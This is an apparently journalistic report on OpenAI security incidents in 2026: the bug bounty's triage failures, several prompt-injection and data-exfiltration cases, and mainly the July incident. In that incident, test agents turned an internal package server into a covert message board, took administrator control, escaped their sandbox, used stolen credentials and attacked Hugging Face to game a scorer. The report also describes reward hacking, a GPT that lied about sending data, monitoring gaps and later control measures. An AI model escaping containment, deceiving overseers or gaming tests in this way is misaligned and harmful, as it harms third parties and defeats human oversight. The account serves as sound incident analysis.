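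There is no public evidence that anyone else used the route, though the researchers wrote that anyone who logged in to the forum could have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex accounts. How serious the risk was depends partly on how long the route was open. The corrected version of libheif had been public since the previous year, so a capable attacker could have compared it with the old one and found the flaw long before July. But without the mistake in the login system, an attacker would have got no further than the forum, and neither OpenAI nor the researchers have said when that mistake first appeared. OpenAI's review of GitHub might show whether anyone else used the route if it covered the months before July, but the company's reported statement about the review gives no dates.

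Some reports have also made the researchers' access sound broader than what they demonstrated. The New York Times wrote that outside researchers had found ways to view employees' internal communications. Pedhapati told the newspaper that the flaw could have given him full access to Slack, including conversations between OpenAI employees, and the researchers' post listed Slack and email among the services they could theoretically have reached. At least in Hacktron's case, though, the researchers say they chose not to view those communications.

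The researchers did not report reaching OpenAI's model-testing environment. The monorepo may well include code that OpenAI uses in its tests, and an intruder could have studied it to learn how the company isolates its models. Studying the code would still have fallen far short of controlling a test or letting a model out of one. Hacktron's break-in and the Hugging Face incident are related mainly because OpenAI had to respond to both at once. According to The Wall Street Journal, the two together led the company to reassign many engineers to security.

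### Reliance on other companies' services

Pedhapati told The New York Times that OpenAI still seemed to follow the security practices of a start-up, because it ran critical infrastructure on other companies' services when it could have built its own tools. He asked why a company would use Slack for its "Manhattan Project", a reference to the secret American programme that developed the atomic bomb.

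A fair amount of evidence supports this view. In the researchers' drawing of the chain that led them to OpenAI's code, the first four of the nine links were third-party software. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) noted that Artifactory, which the agents had exploited earlier in July, was also a third-party product. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed a real attack that had begun in outside code. According to The Hacker News, attackers had inserted malicious software into TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites, and it reached the devices of two OpenAI employees. It then took a few login credentials from internal code repositories that those employees could open. OpenAI said that the attackers had not compromised any customer data or intellectual property.

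The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging systems is another reason to worry about Slack in particular. A company that believes its research is as sensitive as nuclear weapons work should probably consider carefully how much of it staff discuss on ordinary office chat.

But OpenAI wouldn't necessarily be safer if it wrote its own software. Slack has a large security team and many customers who would notice a problem. A chat program written by OpenAI for its own use would have its own flaws, and far fewer outsiders would be looking for them. The researchers have since traced libheif, a library for opening photographs, to products from Slack, Meta and GitHub and to several popular tools for building websites. It would make little sense for each of those companies to write its own version.

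OpenAI made the worst mistake in the Hacktron case, which was to let its help forum's tokens work outside the forum. If the tokens had worked only there, the researchers would have controlled only the forum. They found no flaw in Slack's defences against outsiders, but could have reached Slack through any employees' ChatGPT accounts that were connected to it. A chat program built by OpenAI would have been just as exposed if employees had connected it in the same way.

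A narrower version of Pedhapati's criticism is more convincing. OpenAI let a login from an externally hosted website lead to employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there to its source code, and no further check stopped the researchers. It could have kept all its suppliers and still asked employees to confirm their identity again before an agent opened the monorepo. It could also have prohibited staff from connecting that repository to ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Either measure would have slowed employees down a little, and the second would have made ChatGPT less useful to them.

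Saxe told The New York Times that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a research laboratory that had grown very quickly over four years and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its infrastructure. Saxe was judging the company from outside, but employees gave Reuters a similar description of its priorities.

OpenAI appears to have accepted the narrower criticism. On 6 November it said it would work with Hacktron to check whether its systems remain secure where they connect to other companies' services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). The researchers now have OpenAI's permission to examine such connections, which they did not have when they broke into the forum.

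## Other flaws that researchers reported to OpenAI

The New York Times said that OpenAI at first disregarded outside researchers. That description fits the Objective-See Foundation's case, the other example the Times gave in detail, better than Hacktron's. Several older reports also support it, but one much-discussed complaint about OpenAI's silence was about a leak that turned out not to have happened.

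### The Objective-See Foundation's report

In September 2026 the foundation's researchers told OpenAI about a flaw that an attacker could exploit after breaking into someone's device. The attacker could read all of the victim's ChatGPT conversations and use their browser sessions without their noticing, according to 凤凰网. A browser session keeps someone logged in to a website, so an attacker who can use one may not need the password.

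*Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations et vos sessions* (Loupia, 2026) described a flaw in the ChatGPT app for Mac that is almost certainly the same one. Malware can do plenty of damage without ChatGPT, but macOS restricts what one program can take from another, and malware that takes over a trusted app may be able to use permissions that the user would never have given it. OpenAI had met a related problem two years earlier. The developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito found that the Mac app saved conversations as plain text, without the protection that Apple offers for app data, and wrote a small program that displayed them. OpenAI then updated the app, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024).

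Patrick Wardle told The New York Times that his team's report stalled in the bug bounty programme. It reached the right engineers only after he wrote directly to friends at OpenAI and to Dane Stuckey, its security chief. They all answered promptly. Loupia dated the fix to 25 September. The foundation had reported the flaw that same month, so the fix took at most 24 days, including the delay. OpenAI later acknowledged the flaw in its release notes without giving details.

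OpenAI paid the team $500. Wardle thought this was low for such a serious flaw and less than other companies would have paid. It was close to OpenAI's average payment of $590.95, which DIGIT reported for a three-month period earlier in 2026. OpenAI seems to have treated the flaw as an ordinary one, perhaps because the attacker needed to be on the device already. It paid ten times as much to Parameter Labs, whose researchers had found that signed-in users could lose private data just by opening a shared ChatGPT link. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, called even that payment "a bit cheap".

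Wardle also said that a company with security at its core should have a more mature process. His experience with the programme supports this criticism better than the size of the payment does. A researcher with no friends at OpenAI might have waited much longer or given up.

### How the bug bounty sorts reports

In its contact file for researchers, OpenAI lists Bugcrowd, which handles its bug bounty, first and an email address as an alternative.

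Before reports reach engineers, someone sorts them in a step called triage, checking whether the programme covers the product, whether the problem is real, and whether somebody else has already reported it. Reports that pass get a priority rating and go to engineers, and OpenAI decides on a reward. Duplicates are common. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), about a flaw in the Mac app for Codex, credits one researcher with the original report and another with an independent one.

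Triage saves engineers from reading many worthless reports, but it can also stop a valid report before anyone at OpenAI knows it exists. The clearest example is in PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, which describes a flaw in the pages where developers review what their AI applications have written. The attack used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model will read. The hidden instructions made the model produce a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the victim's private data in the link's address. Even if a developer's application blocked the answer, OpenAI's log loaded the image when the developer opened the log to investigate, sending the data to the attacker.

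PromptArmor filed the report on 17 November 2025, supplied step-by-step instructions three days later and answered questions on three more days. On 4 December the report was closed as "Not applicable". PromptArmor then published its findings, and on 22 January 2026, 66 days after the first report, OpenAI reopened the case and said a fix was under way. OpenAI said it had never seen the original report because Bugcrowd had handled it. PromptArmor was fairly forgiving and wrote that prompt injection is hard to fit into existing categories of vulnerability.

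Benjamin Flesch had made a similar complaint about an earlier flaw, which attackers could have used to make ChatGPT flood other websites with traffic. By his account, posted under the name bflesch, Bugcrowd's staff would not run the short command that reproduced the problem or forward his report to OpenAI.

Reporting a flaw directly to OpenAI instead of through Bugcrowd did not always get it fixed. When the security company Tenable asked for a contact in December 2024, OpenAI referred it to Bugcrowd three times, though Tenable had explained that it could not use the platform. An OpenAI employee then confirmed that Tenable had the right address, and Tenable sent OpenAI's staff a full report on 30 December. An attacker could exploit the flaw by planting instructions in, for example, the comments under a news article. If someone asked ChatGPT to summarise the page, the attacker could obtain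 what ChatGPT had stored about that person. According to the log in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, OpenAI added another person to the conversation on 3 January 2025, and Tenable then asked for an update six times by 16 March. The log records no reply, and OpenAI had not fixed the flaw when Tenable published it.

In a November 2025 policy, OpenAI (2025) said it aimed to acknowledge reports within three business days, and asked researchers to keep a flaw confidential until it had a fix. The policy sets no deadline for the fix. An automatic reply, like the one Tenable received on the first day, would meet the three-day target.

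Flaws specific to AI may not fit clearly into one bounty programme. OpenAI has a separate bounty for safety problems, and its staff may move reports between the two. According to OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, an attack that hijacks someone's agent must work at least half the time to qualify for the safety bounty. This rule keeps engineers from investigating behaviour that happened once by chance. But it is a poor guide to danger, because an attack that works one time in ten is still useful to someone who can try it on a thousand victims.

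### Leaks that may be inventions

Reports that ChatGPT has revealed another user's data are especially hard to verify, because a language model can invent a convincing medical file or business report. Two researchers reported apparent leaks, and OpenAI reached different conclusions about them.

On 29 May 2025, a researcher known as requilence emailed OpenAI to report seeing answers meant for other people. The researcher had avoided Bugcrowd because its terms seemed to forbid discussing a flaw even after a fix. An automatic acknowledgement arrived the same day, but no human replied to that email or to a follow-up on 10 June. On 15 July, requilence published a warning that left out the technical details. OpenAI's security team replied the next morning, 48 days after the first email.

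The supposed leak was text made up by an OpenAI model, which the researcher had been using to transcribe long audio recordings. When a recording exceeded a limit, a bug removed the entire input, and the model answered the empty request with fluent, invented text. One answer looked like a financial analysis of a real company in Kazakhstan, but most of its figures were suspiciously round and did not match public filings. The researcher accepted the explanation and apologised for calling it a leak. OpenAI said it had already fixed the bug.

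This case is therefore evidence only of slow communication. It also helps explain why triage staff are sceptical. But OpenAI could have given the same explanation in June, and a researcher who had found a real leak would also have received no reply.

While using ChatGPT normally, Adam Uzonyi received what looked like another person's health records. A reviewer closed his first report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact. The programme marked his second report as a duplicate, so he filed a third under an urgent title. OpenAI then reopened the case, saying that a wider internal review had confirmed a technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". The case received a P1 rating, for critical flaws, and OpenAI fixed the problem and paid $2,000.

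Whether the records belonged to a real patient is still unclear. In the summary of *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) wrote that OpenAI had confirmed they were authentic, but further on he wrote that it had not. The second statement is safer because, in the message he reproduced, OpenAI said only that the output appeared to contain potentially sensitive information. Still, a critical rating would be a strange response to harmless, made-up records, and OpenAI did not treat requilence's bug as a vulnerability.

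Uzonyi also did not say when he first reported the problem, so it is unclear how long OpenAI took to fix it. Bugcrowd made the case public in August 2026, but his paper is dated July and already describes the reward, which means the first report came in July at the latest. Three reports, an internal review and a payment would normally take weeks, so he probably wrote to OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident.

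Uzonyi recommends that companies check an alleged leak against their own records before closing a report. This is sensible, because outsiders cannot do this check and repeating the prompt may prove nothing. Staff would spend time on many false alarms, but OpenAI could limit the check to reports that contain specific personal details.

### Reports from before the Hugging Face incident

Of the reports from before July 2026, one by the security company Check Point comes closest to what went wrong that month. ChatGPT can write and run programs in an isolated environment, which OpenAI described as unable to connect directly to the internet. Check Point's researchers found a way out through DNS, which computers use to look up the numerical address behind a website's name.

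OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections but still allowed lookups of website names. An attacker could instruct ChatGPT to break private text into fragments and put each one into the name of a website the attacker controlled. Each lookup sent a fragment to the attacker, and the answers could carry commands back in. In one demonstration, a custom version of ChatGPT posed as a personal doctor and sent out a patient's name and its own medical assessment. It said no when asked whether it had sent the data anywhere. The researchers could also run commands inside the environment without ChatGPT's usual safety checks.

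According to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026), OpenAI replied that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished installing the fix on 20 February. The researchers did not complain about how OpenAI treated them.

Check Point's finding resembles the July incident, in which agents also got out of an isolated environment through a supporting service, Artifactory, that OpenAI had left within reach. But Check Point examined a ChatGPT feature that customers use, not the sandboxes in which OpenAI tested its models, and the DNS channel did not depend on a flaw in Artifactory. At most, the finding gave OpenAI a reason to check which services its other isolated environments could reach.

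Zenity Labs also found that one malicious link could create an agent inside a customer's organisation, with a real employee's access and approvals turned off. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI had fixed this by 8 June. Here too, the danger was that an outsider could misuse a product.

None of the reports described here is known to concern OpenAI's test sandboxes. That is unsurprising, because outsiders can examine ChatGPT from their own accounts but ordinarily can't access internal evaluations. A confidential report about the sandboxes could exist, but there is no public sign of one.

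### A pattern at the first step

| Researcher | Date of report | What was exposed | First reply | Time to fix | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable | December 2024 | ChatGPT's memories of a user | Automatic, same day | Unfixed at publication | None reported |
| requilence | 29 May 2025 | Nothing, as it turned out | Automatic, same day; human after 48 days | At most 48 days | None reported |
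| PromptArmor | 17 November 2025 | Data in developers' logs | Triage questions within about a week; OpenAI after 66 days | Fix under way after 66 days | None reported |
| Check Point Research | Not published | Conversations and uploaded files | Not published | Unknown; fixed 20 February 2026 | None reported |
| Uzonyi | Not published; July 2026 at the latest | Possibly another person's health records | Closed as not reproducible | Unknown | $2,000 |
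| Hacktron | 25 July 2026 | Employees' accounts and internal code | Same day | About 14 hours | $6,500 |
| Objective-See | September 2026 | Conversations and browser sessions | Report stalled; date not published | At most 24 days | $500 |

Five of the seven researchers or teams had trouble getting a proper answer, but that proportion is very weak evidence of how OpenAI usually handles reports. OpenAI had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025), and DIGIT put the total at 417 in 2026. Researchers who felt ignored have more reason to write publicly about the process than those whose reports went smoothly. Journalists looking into OpenAI's security will also hear more from researchers with complaints.

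Some of the bias is in the opposite direction. The 417 rewarded reports exclude valid ones that triage staff rejected, and some of the researchers who submitted them may have given up, or kept quiet because of the programme's confidentiality rules. Measuring how often OpenAI mishandles reports would require rechecking a random sample of everything Bugcrowd received. Neither company has published such a review.

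OpenAI responded quickly to Hacktron, and it acted on the reports from PromptArmor and Wardle once the right people noticed them, so these cases do not show that it disregards outsiders in general. Tenable is the main exception. The recurring problem is getting a report past whoever reads it first. This happened often enough between 2024 and 2026 to count as a pattern, although its frequency is unknown. Pusateri's statement that OpenAI acts immediately on researchers' reports is roughly true of some flaws after they reach its engineers, but it omits how long a report can take to get there.

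OpenAI shares responsibility for this with Bugcrowd, since it chose the company and sends researchers there. By January 2026, OpenAI also knew that triage staff had closed a valid report without showing it to OpenAI, but eight months later Wardle still had to write to friends.

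## What OpenAI's own records show before the breach

The only detailed account of what OpenAI noticed in its test sandboxes before the breach comes from the company itself, because outsiders couldn't see into them. OpenAI published the account on 26 August 2026 as a technical report and a shorter post. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post that they should have.

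### The sighting in late May

The trouble began while OpenAI was training models, some weeks before the ExploitGym runs. In training, agents attempt many tasks and receive a reward for success, and a few of the tasks were impossible by mistake. On 8 May, an agent that needed files from Google Drive but had no internet access tried to make Artifactory, the internal package server, fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they didn't need a vulnerability to do this.

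On 26 May, agents got Artifactory to contact the internet for them, partly by using information from the board. The same day, agents in unrelated research work found login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and a small program there that relayed web requests. OpenAI said it had no evidence connecting this activity to the July breach, but its agents were using other people's credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

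Around then, the internal team saw an agent using the board and saw forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not identified the team or said what the team decided. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, concluded that the team chose not to interfere or report what it saw to more senior staff. That may be right, but OpenAI has said only that the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board or its importance.

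It is also unclear how much the team understood. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet, but OpenAI's wording doesn't establish that. Agents had two routes to the internet that month, and one was a caching service that OpenAI provided so that some tasks could use the web. If the team saw only that route, the access may have looked like a wrong setting.

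OpenAI continued training models with the board in place. On 11 June, it began training the highly persistent research model that later did most of the damage at Hugging Face, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The new model could reach Artifactory and read what earlier models had written there.

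OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to this model and found that, as training went on, agents more often probed the systems around them and more often shared data with one another without permission. Training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. One agent, asked to recreate a software library, exploited a flaw in the test setup to copy the original and was rewarded for the result. OpenAI measured these trends only after July, so they were not a warning that anyone had ignored. But the evidence was in the agents' written reasoning, where the company could have looked for it earlier.

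### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym exploited a vulnerability to gain administrator control of Artifactory and created accounts for themselves. Responders investigating the 27 June port sweep worked out that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run could continue.

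The responders' advice is partly understandable. ExploitGym is a hacking test, and hackers scan networks, so the alert could have looked like normal test activity. But the test assigned each agent a specific program to attack, and OpenAI's research network was not among the targets. The responders also don't seem to have realised that agents already controlled the server. According to OpenAI, staff did not find the unauthorised administrator until 5 July.

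The word "advised" leaves open who made the decision. Someone running the evaluation may have asked the on-call staff for their opinion and then chosen to continue, or the staff may have closed the matter themselves. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone more senior heard about the alert.

This makes it harder to blame what happened later entirely on poor communication between departments. By 27 June, security responders had identified the board themselves, so they knew about it whether or not the late-May team had told them. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or did not appreciate what it meant. Either the information was lost inside incident response, or it reached those leaders in a form they didn't understand. OpenAI has not explained which.

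The alert is also easy to miss in OpenAI's publications. The post leaves it out of both the narrative and the timeline, so someone who read only the post would not learn that staff had investigated the agents in June and let them continue. The technical report describes the alert in the text but omits it from a table of key events with dozens of entries. That table mostly lists what agents did, but it also includes the discovery of 5 July and the alert of 19 July.

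### The outage and the restart

Agents kept control of Artifactory for another week. They installed scripts that let them run commands on the server, and late on 4 July they used the server so heavily that they caused an outage. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident. This time they found the unauthorised administrator account and the scripts. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement. They also removed the shared login, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

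This was a competent response to a break-in through faulty software. It did not address why the agents had broken in, and the same agents would face the same tasks once the tests resumed. The rebuild also cleared the message board from the working server. OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage, so the messages may still have been available, but its report does not mention anyone reading them before the restart.

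OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, about two days after taking the server offline. Its report does not name the person who approved it or explain what evidence they had. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server had failed on 6 July, which may have suggested the repair was working.

Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist carried out an independent investigation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), puts the first agent runs in its data at around 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI's table records successful internet access through Artifactory at 00:06, a little over three hours later.

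### Eleven days without an alert

The new round of tests involved tens of thousands of agents. Starting on 8 July, about 1,200 of them reached a rebuilt message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues estimated that roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

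Agents shared login credentials they had found, divided up the work and passed on techniques that had worked. More than 90% of the agents active on the board joined the main part of the attack on 11 July. A few refused, and one wrote in its reasoning that the board's users were doing something "clearly unethical".

The two investigations differ somewhat on the agents' aims. The technical report emphasises a search for solutions to the test, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. The agents then attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's post largely agrees, but adds that its scorer made no such check, so breaking into 41 servers gained the agents nothing on the test.

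OpenAI's records contain no alert between 8 July and 19 July, the period in which its agents did the most harm to others. OpenAI's network did block an agent that tried to connect directly to the internet on 9 July, but the agent then got out through Artifactory. The report doesn't say whether anyone was notified of the blocked attempt.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The stoppage is still unexplained. Wijk and colleagues thought an external process had probably killed the agents, since they had not discussed running out of budget together. It may have been a routine restart. If a person stopped them because of what they were doing, somebody at OpenAI knew of a problem a week before the company says it did. There is no evidence of that, but OpenAI does not mention the stoppage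 in its report.

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI contacted the company four days later as a customer worried about its own data, still unaware that it was responsible.

A monitoring tool's alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials finally exposed the agents at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By then they were attacking OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43, six days after the Hugging Face breach had ended, they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from an OpenAI store. Axios reported that these included credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

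Some of the agents active that day ran on a different unreleased model from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra. They found key material that earlier agents had left on Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement was accurate but covered only the attack on Hugging Face, and the public did not learn about the Astra-family model until late August.

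On 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own investigation, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were probably looking into the same attack.

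### The missing safeguards

OpenAI did not run chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations, though the agents' reasoning contained plenty that such monitors could have flagged. While attacking Hugging Face, one agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", and continued the attack. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have raised an alert before the breach.

The records are less clear about the earlier months. According to the post, OpenAI had been monitoring many of its most advanced training runs, and the message board first appeared in training. OpenAI doesn't say whether it monitored the runs where the board appeared. If it did, the monitors either missed the board for weeks or flagged it to people who did nothing. If not, monitoring was patchy in training as well as in evaluations. The late-May team may even have noticed the board through a monitor.

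OpenAI removed its hacking filters to measure what the models could do, but that reason applies less clearly to some of the other protections it had turned off. The tests ran without the standing instructions that usually tell customers' agents to stay within their task, and without the review system OpenAI offers, in which another model checks risky actions. OpenAI later found that production instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside an ExploitGym task. It did not report whether they also lowered the model's hacking score, which would matter for a test meant to find the upper limit of its ability.

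Artifactory was there so that agents could install software without contacting public sites themselves. This was sensible, but it made one complicated server the main barrier between the agents and the outside world. Many sandboxes shared that server, so agents in separate tests could also find one another there.

OpenAI wrote that it had tested and validated the sandbox. Reuters' sources complained about a lack of regular reviews. Both can be true, because a single check can miss a flaw or become outdated when someone changes a setting.

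The tests made matters worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents still had very large budgets to work on them and rarely gave up. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that could stop and report a broken task would have had less reason to look for a way out of the sandbox.

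OpenAI's responders also lacked a quick way to shut down an evaluation everywhere. They started stopping ExploitGym on the afternoon of 19 July and had fully blocked new runs by the next day. The company has since described clearer rules for who can halt a run, which suggests that staff in June and July may not have been sure who could.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI wrote this history of itself while state attorneys general were demanding information from it, so it had reason to be careful about what it admitted. It still admitted much that it could have kept quiet, including the sighting in May and the decision in June. Companies rarely invent facts that make them look worse, so these admissions are probably reliable. OpenAI's explanations deserve more scepticism, especially its statement about what leaders did not know, because that statement protects those leaders and outsiders cannot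 check it.

The biggest gap is the staff's reasoning. Mowshowitz complained that the technical report contains almost no direct quotations from the models' reasoning and no account of what employees were thinking. The first complaint is a little harsh, since OpenAI's post of the same day quotes several agents, but neither document explains what employees were thinking. The public can read what an agent wrote when it found the message board, but nothing the on-call staff wrote when they decided that the run could continue.

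Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted other omissions. OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents or respond when Forlini asked about them. OpenAI's report also contained no code, whereas Hugging Face's account, published on 29 July, included code and evidence from its systems. The missing instructions may matter less than they seem to, because the outside investigators saw them and wrote that they clearly told agents to use only the intended vulnerability. Code would help security engineers check how the attack worked, but it wouldn't explain why OpenAI's staff let the run continue in June.

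### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

The outside investigation has the same gap, because OpenAI did not ask the researchers to examine its staff's decisions. The agreement of 29 July set seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was out of scope.

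OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. This excluded the sighting in late May and the detection on 19 July. The period did include the June alert and the restart, but nobody had asked the researchers to judge whether staff had handled them well. The researchers also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or try to confirm it. Their work provides strong evidence about what the agents did in July, but almost none about what people at OpenAI knew beforehand.

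Within these limits, they had unusually good access. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but worked there for six, because OpenAI invited them back twice when they needed more data. They took no payment. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, with the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

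Three people could not read that much in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. They reported that the model made mistakes they did not catch for some time, tended to accept the perspective of the agents it was studying, and might have misled them without their noticing. About 7% of the records also contained false entries that agents had planted while testing ways to deceive the scorer, though the ones the researchers found were small and obvious. These problems affect the finer details more than the main findings. Hugging Face's evidence independently confirms that the attack happened and how far it got.

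Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, praised the researchers but criticised the fact that OpenAI, which had built the model and let it escape, decided who would investigate and what they could see. The researchers could not run the model responsible for most of the attack, and they received much of their best data late. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the researchers' understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" during the last visit, which is a reason to worry that another visit might have changed it further.

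OpenAI has a partial defence. It had quarantined the model because it was dangerous, and it told the researchers that its own staff could not use it either. A company in an emergency also cannot easily give outsiders unrestricted access to its systems. But these reasons do not explain why management was not questioned. Interviewing the on-call staff about 27 June would not have required access to a dangerous model.

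OpenAI's understanding has also continued to change. On its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that it first saw the incident mainly as a security problem and only later as one of models pursuing their tasks in ways it had not intended. Responders seem to have made the same mistake on 5 July, when they repaired the server and restarted the agents. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the company was still reviewing its models' past activity in September and said the work would take significant time. The technical report's table includes an entry from before the events the report describes in detail. On 20 April, an agent wrote a file to Artifactory, the first known case of its kind. OpenAI has not said what the agent was doing or whether anyone noticed.

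## What OpenAI changed after July and what failed again in September

In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring automatic monitoring of tests on its most capable models, months after two employees warned executives by email that such tests lacked proper monitoring. In September, one of its models reached the internet again. The new monitoring flagged the model within minutes, but the barriers that should have kept it offline had failed.

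### The August measures

When OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped every run in its research clusters that let an advanced model execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed models to run code again in a more limited way, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also shut down and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage.

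OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, also described a slower pace of training. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The two-week pause did not apply to models that OpenAI meant to keep for research, though one of those had led the attack in July. The earlier, broader stop on running code did cover them.

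OpenAI also started to separate its sandboxes more strictly. It removed shared services that agents might attack, cut back permanent access rights, and designed its network so that an agent could not reach the internet just by breaking into one service, as had been possible with Artifactory. Much of this work was unfinished in August, and many runs involving Astra, the company's next family of models, were on hold until it was done.

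The monitoring rule most closely matches what the two employees had written about. OpenAI said in its August post that it had left evaluations out because it considered its most advanced training runs and employees' use of advanced models riskier. Executives had reportedly given the employees a different reason, the need for speed. Both explanations may be true, since managers who thought tests were fairly safe would have been more willing to prioritize the release date. Leaving evaluations out was still poor judgement, because some of those tests required models to hack with the usual filters turned off.

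OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in an evaluation. For Astra models, the rule covers any use of tools inside the company. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which check the model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

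The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. That makes the executives' reported answer a little easier to understand, because computing power used for monitoring is not available for tests or training. But OpenAI did find enough computing power for it, and the company has not said that monitoring made any test take longer.

When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff seem to have needed a reason to stop a run. The rule still depends on staff to act, and OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it eventually wanted severe alerts to shut down runs automatically. It was also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate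 a concern and who can approve a restart.

None of this proves that OpenAI had listened to its employees. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). It had decided on 7 August that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability, and its safety policy committed it to pausing development at that level. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's abilities. It did not mention the emails in either August post. The measures are good evidence that the employees had identified a real gap, but OpenAI might well have closed it that summer even if nobody had written to executives.

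### The escape in September

About a week after OpenAI's technical report, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who had investigated the July incident, calling it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. Cotra argued that even if OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes, its agents would be much more capable in six months, and would keep looking for holes if they were still as motivated to cheat as the July agents had been. Cotra wanted developers to train models without that motivation, and wanted common rules for all companies.

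OpenAI had started on the first of these. It was changing its training to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from other agents. Such training takes time to reach new models, and nobody can yet be sure how well it works. In the meantime, OpenAI depended on barriers and monitoring.

On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agent sent a question to another company's public chatbot. OpenAI said its new monitoring system flagged the event within 15 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布下一代新模型GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story. In July, agents had used the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them.

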